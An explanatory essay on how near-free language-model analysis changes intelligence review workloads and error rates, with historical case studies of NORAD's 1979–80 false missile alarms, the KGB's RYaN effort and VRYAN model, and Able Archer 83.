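# How Near-Free Machine Analysis Changes Military and Intelligence Decisions

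## From raw data to decision, and what cheap analysis changes

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements on which a commander or an official can act. Analysts draw on satellite photographs, informants, newspapers and signals intelligence, which is information from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Their judgements, called assessments, might cover what a ship carries or whether a building is a military target. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes this arrangement as delegation. Decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them, because a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles.

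Until recently people wrote nearly every assessment, so the number of analysts limited the number of reports. Large language models, AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, summarise and write reports, loosen that limit. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), described managers who had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents, but predicted that later systems would transform intelligence analysis. As of late 2026, a commercial model can read a long file and produce a finished-looking report for well under a dollar.

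Somebody still has to check that report before anyone acts on it, and few people are qualified to do so. Mistakes they miss can lead to an attack on the wrong building, or to escalation, which makes a confrontation more violent or wider. Whether cheap analysis makes such mistakes more or less common depends mostly on how the checking changes.

### The decision pipeline

The decision pipeline runs from collecting data, through processing, analysis, review and distribution, to a commander's or official's decision. CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides the work a little differently, into five stages: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. It presents the cycle as a system of checks and balances. An invented report illustrates these checks.

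Suppose an admiral has to take a convoy through a narrow strait in five days and asks whether the country on the north shore is preparing to fire on it. An officer who manages collection turns the question into tasks: photograph the barracks of the coastal missile brigade, listen to the brigade's supply office, and ask an informant in the port what he has noticed. This officer also checks that each task is relevant, because pictures of the barracks won't help the admiral if the launchers left a month ago.

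Collection brings in three items. A satellite photographs six long trucks under canvas near the shore. A listening post records a telephone call in which a supply clerk orders twelve "tubes" to the coast road by Thursday. An informant reports that a driver told him about missiles. Technical staff confirm the time and place of the photograph and the recording, and that the telephone belongs to the supply office. The informant's handler asks whether the informant saw anything himself and how often he has been right before.

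Processing turns recordings and images into something an analyst can use. A linguist translates the call. The clerk's word can mean a launch tube or a length of pipe, and the linguist, who knows which brigade is on the call, writes "launch tube". A second linguist should notice the ambiguity and add a note about it. An imagery specialist measures the trucks and writes a caption.

The analyst then combines the three items and writes in a draft that the brigade is probably moving twelve missiles to firing positions on the coast road. Analytic tradecraft is the set of methods analysts use to weigh sources, test alternatives and state confidence. Good tradecraft here would mean writing down what else could explain the evidence (someone is laying a water main), working out what would distinguish that from a missile move (trenches, cranes, welding gear), and then deciding whether the evidence supports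 "probably".

Next, a senior analyst who did not write the draft reviews it. In the United States this review follows written standards, which *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) discusses. The reviewer goes back to the sources and finds that the imagery specialist had read the translation before captioning the trucks "missile transporters". The reviewer also finds that the informant's driver was repeating gossip from the same supply office, so the three sources amount to a single word in one telephone call.

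Provenance is the record of where each claim in a report came from and what people or programs did to it on the way. Without it, the reviewer could not have traced the caption back to the translation. The reviewer had found a correlated error, which is the same mistake appearing in several sources or checkers because they share a cause. Such errors are dangerous because they look like agreement.

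If the reviewer had missed all this, the assessment would have become finished intelligence, which analysts have reviewed and issued in a standard form for decision-makers. Editors and watch officers decide who receives it, how fast, and how much it reveals about its sources. They also have to make sure the word "probably" stays in when somebody cuts the report to a one-line alert. They have more to handle in a crisis. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, lists situation reports, special memoranda and oral briefings on top of the regular daily publications.

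The admiral gets two sentences. His intelligence officer can ask how sure the analysts are and what would be lost by waiting a day for another photograph. The admiral can delay, change route, or ask for a strike on the trucks. A strike request goes to a targeting cell, the team that finds, checks and proposes targets for attack. He cannot redo the translation. Each stage relies on the checks done at the stage before it.

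Real staffs do not follow the cycle so neatly. Morris, in *What Are the Shortcomings of the Intelligence Cycle*, an article for the Australian navy, calls the cycle simplistic and the actual process far more haphazard. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes using AI to run collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time, with each adjusting to the others. That would save hours, and the admiral has only five days. But the imagery specialist would also see the mistaken translation sooner, and the error had originally spread through that kind of sharing. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, AI has so far sped up some parts of the cycle, such as the analysis of drone video, but modernisation across the whole cycle, including validation and dissemination, is uneven.

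### The cost of one more report

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more item once the system exists. It is easy to calculate for a machine-written assessment because the companies that run the models charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Suppose a model reads 50,000 tokens of source material (over a hundred pages) and writes a 2,000-token report (three or four pages). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, prices one of the most capable models on sale at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The reading costs 40 cents and the writing 8 cents, for a total of 48 cents. At the prices OpenAI had posted by late September 2026, the same job costs 60 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 0.6 cents with the small model GPT-6 Luna.

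The CIA's vacancy notice *Analysis Careers Job in Washington, DC* (2025) offers analysts between $78,083 and $170,820 a year for grades 8 to 15. On the general federal scale, OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) lists pay around Washington at the first step of grade 13 as $58.35 an hour, or about $467 for an eight-hour day before benefits and overheads. If an analyst paid at that rate takes a day to produce a report of this kind, the same money would buy about 970 reports from Fable 5.2, or nearly 78,000 from Luna.

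The comparison favors the machine in some ways, because it leaves out the analyst's knowledge of the country and memory of which informant exaggerates. A model also costs more to run if it reasons at length or goes through the file several times, but even at ten times the price, the report costs under five dollars.

Other costs do not shrink in the same way. The posted prices are for commercial services, and an agency cannot send secret intercepts to one of those. It needs a model on its own classified network, with the hardware, security approval and cleared staff to run it. OpenAI charges 10% extra for endpoints under FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, but that surcharge is for a commercial service and does not show what a classified one would cost. Commercial terms can also be awkward. Anthropic by default keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety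 monitoring, and sends many queries about biology and cyber security to less capable models, which would matter to an analyst writing about a weapons programme. The agency must also connect the model to databases that were never built for it and to the agency's own report formats. These costs are large, but most of them are fixed, so producing one more report adds little to them.

Checking, by contrast, recurs with every report. An hour of a reviewer's time at the first step of grade 14 costs $68.96, more than 140 times what the draft cost. If each machine-written report got that hour, the review would make up over 99% of the combined cost, and a manager who had to save money or time would find little to save anywhere else.

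Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that once AI makes technical collection cheap for everybody, collection stops giving anybody much of an advantage, and value moves to whatever is still scarce. He compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models made fortunes when few gamblers had them, but human judgement regained the edge once every serious gambler did. For Mulligan, the scarce resource in spying is the human source. In a headquarters, it is likely to be experienced people's time.

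### Minutes per report

Review capacity, the hours qualified people have to check assessments before anyone acts on them, grows slowly. Small Wars Journal's *Drowning In Data* (2026), by a former army intelligence analyst, argues that the gap between what the United States collects and what its analysts can handle is already so wide that targeted hiring would barely narrow it.

Simple arithmetic shows what follows if output rises and review capacity does not. The numbers are illustrative; nobody measured them in a real agency. Ten reviewers each have six hours a day for checking, which makes 3,600 minutes. Of the reports that reach them, 5% are wrong in some way that matters. A reviewer who spends t minutes on a wrong report misses the error with probability exp(−t/20), which means that the chance of a miss starts at 100%, halves about every 14 minutes, and is down to 5% after an hour. With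 N reports a day, each gets t = 3,600/N minutes, and the number of errors that pass is

N × (error rate) × exp(−t/20).

At 60 reports a day, reviewers can spend an hour on each. Three of the 60 are wrong, and reviewers miss an average of 0.15 of these a day, or roughly one a week. At 600 reports a day, reviewers have six minutes for each. Thirty are wrong, and reviewers miss 74% of them, so about 22 wrong reports get through each day.

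| Case | Reports a day | Minutes for each | Wrong when written | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write, 5% wrong | 60 | 60 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Machines write, 5% wrong | 600 | 6 | 30 | 22 |
| Machines write, 1% wrong | 600 | 6 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Machines write, 5% wrong, 60 former writers join the reviewers | 600 | 42 | 30 | 3.7 |
| Machines write, 1% wrong, 60 former writers join the reviewers | 600 | 42 | 6 | 0.7 |

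Output rose tenfold and errors about 150-fold. The increase in output accounts for a factor of ten, and the hurry accounts for the other factor of 15, which is the one the admiral would notice. The share of wrong reports on his desk rose from about one in 400 to one in 27, and the wrong reports look the same as the correct ones.

Even if machines write more accurately and cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, 4.4 errors a day still get through, about 30 times the original 0.15. To get back to 0.15 through accuracy alone, the machines would have to be wrong only about once in 3,000 reports.

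The last two rows of the table reflect the objection that review capacity need not stay fixed. *The Analytic Edge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that automation will leave analysts with fewer tasks and more time for expert judgement. If 60 analysts used to write one report a day each and machines now do the writing, those 60 people can review. Review time rises back to 42 minutes a report, and at a 1% error rate fewer than one error a day gets through, even with ten times as many reports as before. An agency could also keep issuing 60 reports and spend the freed time checking them, and then almost no errors would get through. The danger therefore comes from managers choosing to use the saving for more reports or fewer analysts instead of more review.

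They might also use triage, which means sorting items so that scarce checking time goes to the ones that matter most. Small Wars Journal recommends having AI screen the incoming material and pass only items above a set threshold to a person. In the example, reviewers could pick 60 of the 600 reports and spend a full hour on each. About 27 errors would then pass, more than the 22 under even treatment, because the other 540 reports would go out unchecked. Triage may still be the better choice, because if commanders act only on the chosen 60, the number of errors behind actual decisions falls back to 0.15. But this depends on accurate sorting, since no reviewer will see an important report that is mistakenly marked as routine. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, which is a report of a threat or target that is not there. When the base rate is low, meaning that the thing looked for is rare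 among the items examined, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

The formula also assumes that people check a machine's draft as carefully as a colleague's. In experiments, psychologists have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Small Wars Journal attributes it to a belief that machines are more objective than people, and warns that analysts may accept a targeting assessment from an AI system that they would have questioned from a person. If this bias made each minute of review half as effective, the errors that pass at 600 reports a day would rise only from 22 to 26, because six minutes of review per report didn't catch many anyway. At 60 reports a day, they would rise from 0.15 to 0.67, more than four times as many. The relative increase is therefore larger in offices where careful review had been catching most errors.

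### When machines do the checking

But if a machine can write a report for 48 cents, another can check it for about as much, and machines can work around the clock. Anthropic already advertises that Fable 5.2 "questions and verifies its own work".

If a machine checker catches nine in ten of the 30 errors in the 600 reports before the reviewers see them, three errors remain. The reviewers miss 74% of those in their six minutes, so about 2.2 errors a day get through. Three such checkers in a row, each failing independently of the others, would leave 0.03 errors a day for the reviewers, who would let through about 0.02, or one every six or seven weeks. That is far fewer than got through when human writers produced a tenth as many reports, so on these assumptions cheap analysis makes the intelligence better.

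The result depends on assuming independence. If some errors instead come from a cause that the writer and all the checkers share, no checker will see them.

| Share of errors that no checker can see | Errors that pass, one checker | Errors that pass, three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| One-fifth | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Half | 12.2 | 11.1 |

With half the errors shared, the second and third checkers are almost worthless, and a hundred would do no better. To get back to the original 0.15 errors a day, the blind spots in common could cover no more than about one error in 150. (The table is generous in another way, since it charges no human time for settling the checkers' objections, some of which will be wrong.)

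In the missile truck example, a shared error might come from giving every checker the same evidence. Ten checkers that receive only the English translation and the draft will all find that they match, because the translation has "launch tube" and the draft has missiles. A checker with the original recording and a dictionary might find a mismatch, as might one with the photograph but not its caption. Much of the checkers' independence therefore has to come from giving them different evidence. Using a different model may also help, since two copies of one model had the same training and are likely to misread some things in the same way.

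Price slightly favors having the same model check its own report. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for material that its system still holds from an earlier request, so the model that wrote the report can reread the same file, read the draft and write 1,000 tokens of objections for about seven cents. A rival company's model has to read everything afresh, so the same job costs about 57 cents with GPT-6 Astra. The cheaper check is therefore also the one more likely to repeat the writer's mistake. But the 50-cent difference is very small compared with the cost of an hour of a reviewer's time, so it hardly justifies an agency settling for self-checking.

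Analysts have to consider whether their signals are independent even when no machine is involved. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical study of the warnings before Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must choose between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. She must also judge whether her signals are independent or correlated. Two independent signs of an attack should make her much more confident that one is coming than two versions of the same sign would.

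Machines can also speed up human checking, and this may be the most useful thing they do. A reviewer of the missile report spends most of an hour finding the recording, the photograph and the informant's file. If the software linked each sentence to its source, the same check might take six minutes instead of sixty. The 20 in the formula would become 2, and 1.5 errors a day would get through in 600 reports. Adding a truly independent machine checker that catches nine in ten of those errors would reduce the figure to 0.15, the same as the old staff's original figure, with ten times the output. Whether a real system could come close to that needs to be tested. It would at least have to record the source of each claim from the first stage onwards, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the sources from the finished text.

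### Signals, noise and leaders

Fewer errors per report would still not guarantee better warning. Long before language models existed, two American scholars studied why governments with plenty of information fail to see an attack coming.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) examined the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), she concluded that the United States had the relevant material but missed the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant" material around it. She called the clues that pointed to the attack signals and the rest noise. The two were hard to tell apart in December 1941. Messages that look like plain warnings today were ambiguous then, some did not even fit an air attack on Hawaii, and good evidence supported all the wrong interpretations. Analysts were also scattered among the military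 services, which made the task harder. Intelligence people came to call this difficulty the Roberta Wohlstetter problem, and the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 cited her book.

Cheap analysis affects both sides of her distinction. Software that goes through every intercept may find a signal that nobody had time to read, and it can compare files that separate services would have kept apart. It can also write a well-argued report for each wrong interpretation. In 1941, a checker who compared such a report with its sources would have passed it, because the sources were real and did support it. The scrutiny model counts mistakes that a careful reader could find in a report, but some of the worst warning failures involved few such mistakes.

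An enemy can add noise on purpose. Mulligan imagines a country that produces ten convincing fake telephone calls for every real one of intelligence value. Perfectly transcribing and translating all eleven would not help the listener tell which is real. A human agent who knows that a particular call took place could identify it. Mulligan admits that human sources can also be deceptive, since an informant can use a language model to invent plausible secrets to sell.

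Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that the major failures of warning came mostly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and much less from analysts who overlooked data. He thought no reorganisation could prevent failure altogether, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms agencies adopt after one disaster fade before the next. He kept this view in a later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, calling such limits "inherent enemies" that resist defeat whoever is in charge. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's work that still drives much research: accurate signals are always somewhere in the pipeline before a major failure, yet the failure happens anyway.

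According to a footnote in Betts's 1978 article, Israeli commanders rated the probability of an Arab attack higher in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost credibility by being wrong in May and could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. In another footnote, Betts notes that American decision-makers in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to refined analysis. Before the October war, by contrast, fresh warning signs were set aside because finished intelligence had played down the chance of war. A rule to give raw reports more weight would have helped in 1973 but hurt in 1974. Betts also mentions that as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work, even though they were then produced on typewriters.

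If Betts is right, machine analysis should disappoint its enthusiasts, because it adds to the reports that leaders already leave unread. It should also worry them, because 600 reports a day create many more chances for false alarms. Betts rejected several popular remedies, such as having advocates argue rival interpretations in front of the leader, partly because leaders have no time for them. That objection is weaker than it was in 1978, because software can cut a forty-page dissent to one page or answer an admiral's questions about it at two in the morning. His other objection still holds. He wrote that when rival advocates have equal resources and the data are poor, the process strengthens mistaken arguments along with sound ones, and a leader who isn't an expert has trouble choosing between experts who disagree. An admiral would still have to make that choice after reading one excellent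 page on missiles and another on water mains.

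## Nuclear warning systems, 1979 to 1984

Long before language models existed, the United States and the Soviet Union partly automated the assessment in which a mistake would be most dangerous, whether the other side was about to launch a nuclear attack. American computers turned satellite and radar signals into a count of incoming missiles within seconds. The Soviet effort was slower, with spies abroad filling in lists of warning signs while a computer compared the strength of the two countries. Both systems raised false alarms. American officers dismissed theirs in minutes, or half an hour at most, but the Soviet alarm had no clear point at which anyone could declare it over.

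### How an alarm climbed

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada ran jointly from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, used satellites to detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and radars to track the missile itself. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this an important cross-check. Something that sets off an infrared detector by mistake is unlikely to produce a missile's track on radar as well. There was little time to compare the two, because a missile from Soviet territory would arrive in about 30 minutes and one from a submarine could arrive sooner.

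Three other command posts also received warning data: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four posts. NORAD also sent the other three the results of its computer analysis. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays of a submarine attack, one fed directly by the sensors and the other by NORAD.

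An alarm had to pass through a series of telephone conferences before it reached the president. In the first, the missile display conference, the duty officers at the four posts compared their information. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director quickly told the others whether a launch threatened North America. If NORAD's commander thought it might, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order early steps to help forces survive, such as having airborne command posts take off. The last step, the missile attack conference, would include the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

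Hart and Goldwater published the counts for eighteen months.

| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences | Missile attack conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 | 0 |

There were 3,850 display conferences in total, or about seven a day. Under 4% of them concerned a possible threat to the continent, and about one in 960 led to a threat assessment conference. There were no real attacks. Conferences were frequent because the designers had made the satellites sensitive enough not to miss a launch, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket motor. Some of the routine conferences dealt only with a change in a sensor's position or settings.

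*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists five serious alarms but does not count routine ones. Hart and Goldwater list four serious alarms, because they leave out the events of 6 June 1980. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, records that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, so four is probably right.

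Two of the four alarms began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon woke William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three west-coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Technically, the duty officer should have called in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered doing so but held off. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

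The other was a Soviet exercise on 15 March 1980, in which four missiles flew from near the Kuril Islands. The computers projected a fan of possible paths for each. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had worked properly in this case, but the missile's destination was uncertain.

### The test attack of 9 November 1979

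The third alarm came from inside NORAD. Staff were testing the command's new computers with software that simulated a mass Soviet attack, and the simulation appeared at once on live warning displays in Colorado, in Nebraska and at the Pentagon. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test software moved into the live system. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that his engineers could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

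According to the National Security Archive, the screens eventually showed 1,400 missiles. The simulated attack had been written to look realistic, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave the timing of the false alarm in a memorandum for President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that could not happen in a real mass attack. NORAD began to notice them at about one minute. The satellites and their data links were working normally but had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had found no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. According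 to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to declare that there was no attack.

The direct line from the sensors to the command posts stopped this alarm because it bypassed the computer running the simulation. If the other posts had seen only NORAD's processed display, three screens would have agreed through a correlated error, since all of them would have been repeating one test program.

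Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off anyway, though the president was not aboard. Launch crews for the Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

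Brown also told Carter that NORAD had made a repeat impossible by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and advance warning. Test data still entered the live system twice more within four months, though by other routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a radar site under test mistook a simulated target for a real one on 5 March, and how an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position on 6 March. Because of the new rule, all users had known about the 6 March test for 72 hours, so they recognised the error at once.

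### The faulty chip of June 1980

On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Only NORAD's technicians responded, by starting to look for the cause. They had not found it six days later, when the fault returned in the early morning. The table combines times from Hart and Goldwater, from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) and from a military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*.

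| Minutes after the first false display | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later. SAC calls NORAD, which has detected none. |
| Under 2 | SAC sends all alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| About 4 | SAC's screen has cleared. Crews shut down the engines but stay aboard. |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
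| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles. |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards the screen shows 220 missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed. |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 26 | Pacific Command starts to launch its flying command post. |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack. |
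| 32 | The conference ends. |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert. |

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the June data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were getting different numbers. These data were much easier to reject than the November data, which showed a coherent simulated attack that could be identified as false only by checking the sensors.

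The cause was a 46-cent chip in a machine that formatted NORAD's results as messages to the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines were open, and the field for the number of missiles normally contained zeros. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack. That helped NORAD deny that an attack was under way, but its officers could not see what their computer was sending to the other posts.

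The slow step that night was moving from private doubt about the warning to an official end to the incident. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference triggered standard actions, and Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming. The procedure had no step for declaring a warning false and stopping the response, so the officer used the next level of alert. If tensions had been higher that month, Soviet intelligence might have noticed the aircraft leave and wondered why.

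NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, which reappeared on 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and Maryland's showed 2,020. A software trap installed after the first incident failed to catch the error. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD reported no confidence in the displays within about four minutes, and the display conference closed soon after, but SAC stayed on alert until minute 17.

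Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained why SAC reacted to data it doubted. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC always kept some armed bombers in the air. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, so any warning, even one unlikely to be real, meant getting the crews ready to take off before missiles could hit the runways. This step was reversible, and Brown thought it modest compared with the airborne patrols. Hart and Goldwater agreed that it was prudent. Even so, new rules required SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors before alerting the crews. NORAD also gained a display of its own outgoing messages and switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. A new format for line checks contained no missile numbers.

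People who studied these incidents disagree about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater said the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war, because trained people had correctly evaluated bad data. Five years later, GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials took too much comfort from good luck. A false alarm during a crisis, or one that coincided with a real Soviet missile test, might have made officers more nervous.

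The documents support the senators' account of what happened. Sagan's point about timing is hard to answer, because none of the four alarms came in a week when Washington expected a war. Frequent false alarms also carry the opposite risk, and Brown told Carter he was determined that they should not cause "a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater wondered whether controllers who coped well with stray data could also have recognised a real attack that began that way.

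### Looking for signs of war

Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack that radar would detect too late. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* describes their concern about the Pershing II, an American missile due in Europe in late 1983 that could reach the Soviet Union in minutes and might destroy its nuclear command before anyone could respond. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, therefore set out in 1981 to detect a decision to attack before any missile was launched. It called the effort RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack.

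KGB headquarters, known as the Centre, gave its stations in NATO capitals lists of indicators to watch. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published the instructions his station received in February 1983. Officers were to count the lit windows and parked cars at the Ministry of Defence outside working hours, and to learn the routes by which officials would evacuate. They were also to watch for a drive to collect blood and a rise in the price paid to donors, although British donors are not paid. Other indicators were the mass slaughter of cattle and unusual contacts between the government and church leaders or bankers.

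Each item has some logic, since a government preparing for nuclear war might well stockpile blood and meat. But the signs can also have innocent causes, as when a ministry works late on its budget. Suppose a station watches 20 indicators, and each independently has a 10% chance of appearing in any fortnight for innocent reasons. The station would see an average of two signs a fortnight, and at least one in 88% of fortnights (1 − 0.9²⁰). Over a year it could report 52 signs even if nobody was planning a war. NORAD's officers could compare an odd reading with thousands of earlier ones that had meant nothing. A reader in Moscow would have needed a similar record of lit windows in Whitehall, but stations were instructed to report signs of preparation, not to provide a history of harmless ones.

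Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway, because the Centre had asked for them and contradicting it was bad for their careers. Reporting a suspicious light counted as doing the job, while an officer who explained it away had nothing to show for his fortnight's work. The Centre read the reports as confirmation and asked for more. Similar reports from several capitals added little evidence, because every station was looking for the signs on the Centre's list, which is another example of correlated error.

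Gordievsky's account deserves some caution because he was a defector and saw only one station closely. But Benjamin Fischer, in a 1997 study published by the CIA, judged that the alert reflected genuine fear more than propaganda. Soviet intelligence in the early 1980s believed that the overall balance of power, which the Soviets called the "correlation of world forces", was turning against the USSR.

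### Forty thousand factors and one score

The KGB also tried to calculate that balance. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the White House, completed a secret review of the war scare. It described a KGB unit that ran a computer program called the VRYAN model. The program was meant to measure the correlation of forces objectively and to warn when the Soviet Union's relative strength had fallen so low that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified.

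The Soviet program's database held "over 40,000 weighted elements", according to a review quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. The elements were military, political and economic factors, chosen largely because Soviet experts thought these factors had decided the war against Nazi Germany. The program fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, though they would have liked 70, and dangerously inferior at 40. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

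A score like this can approach the danger line when nobody is planning an attack. Imagine that it starts at 60, and that American strength by these measures grows 4% a year and Soviet strength 1%. After n years it is

60 × (1.01 / 1.04)ⁿ,

which reaches 40 in about 14 years. The growth rates are invented, but the direction is the one that worried Moscow. A slow economy at home could raise the alarm as effectively as anything done in Washington.

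The program's designers assumed that Soviet weakness would lead the United States to attack, as Germany had in 1941, when it expected the Soviet Union to collapse. The 40,000 elements could not test that assumption, because they all measured strength and none could show that a stronger United States had no wish to attack. More data would have made the score more precise but no better as a warning. The score was also dangerous, because a prediction of an American first strike was also an argument for the Soviet Union to strike first.

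There is good evidence that the KGB's computer model existed, but its influence on the Politburo, or on any particular Soviet decision, remains a guess. The advisory board thought the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the model during the scare. The National Security Archive has found some support for this in an article that American officials collected after the events of 1983, which mentions a Soviet method that "cataloged and computerized" the correlation of forces. But the article may refer to a different computer, which Gordievsky said was in the Ministry of Defence.

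### Able Archer 83

US-Soviet relations were already bad in the autumn of 1983. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. From 7 to 11 November, NATO staffs held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. They moved no nuclear weapons, but Soviet planners had long thought an attacker might use an exercise as cover, and this one included new message formats and a simulated rise through the alert levels.

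On the night of 8 November, according to Fischer's study, the Centre sent urgent telegrams to its stations in western Europe about a nonexistent alert at American bases. The telegrams suggested several explanations, from extra security after the bombing of a US barracks in Beirut to the countdown for a nuclear attack. Meanwhile, Soviet forces flew more reconnaissance missions and raised the readiness of air units in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the activity and advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. The exercise ended on schedule and the tension eased.

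In 1984, a special estimate by American analysts found that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. The advisory board later criticised such estimates as overconfident. It concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015).

Several historians think the calmer view was closer to the truth. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives in former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYaN was far from operational in November 1983, and that Eastern observers followed the Able Archer exercise without much alarm. A KGB catalogue of 292 indicators, preserved in East German files, is dated a year after the exercise, which fits his argument that the system was still being built. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian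 at Harvard, found no discussion of the exercise in the Politburo's records. Moscow also had better sources than reports of lit windows, including Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, who later said he had reported no preparations for an attack.

These objections weaken the claim that the exercise nearly started a war more than they weaken the evidence that some Soviet forces went to higher readiness, which American analysts accepted at the time. The model probably played a small part. It produced a score of national strength that changed slowly, and nothing yet published connects that score to any order given that week. The model may have made a sudden attack seem more plausible to people who were already reading alarming telegrams, but if Miles is right about the state of the system, even that effect was limited.

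### A question that sensors could answer

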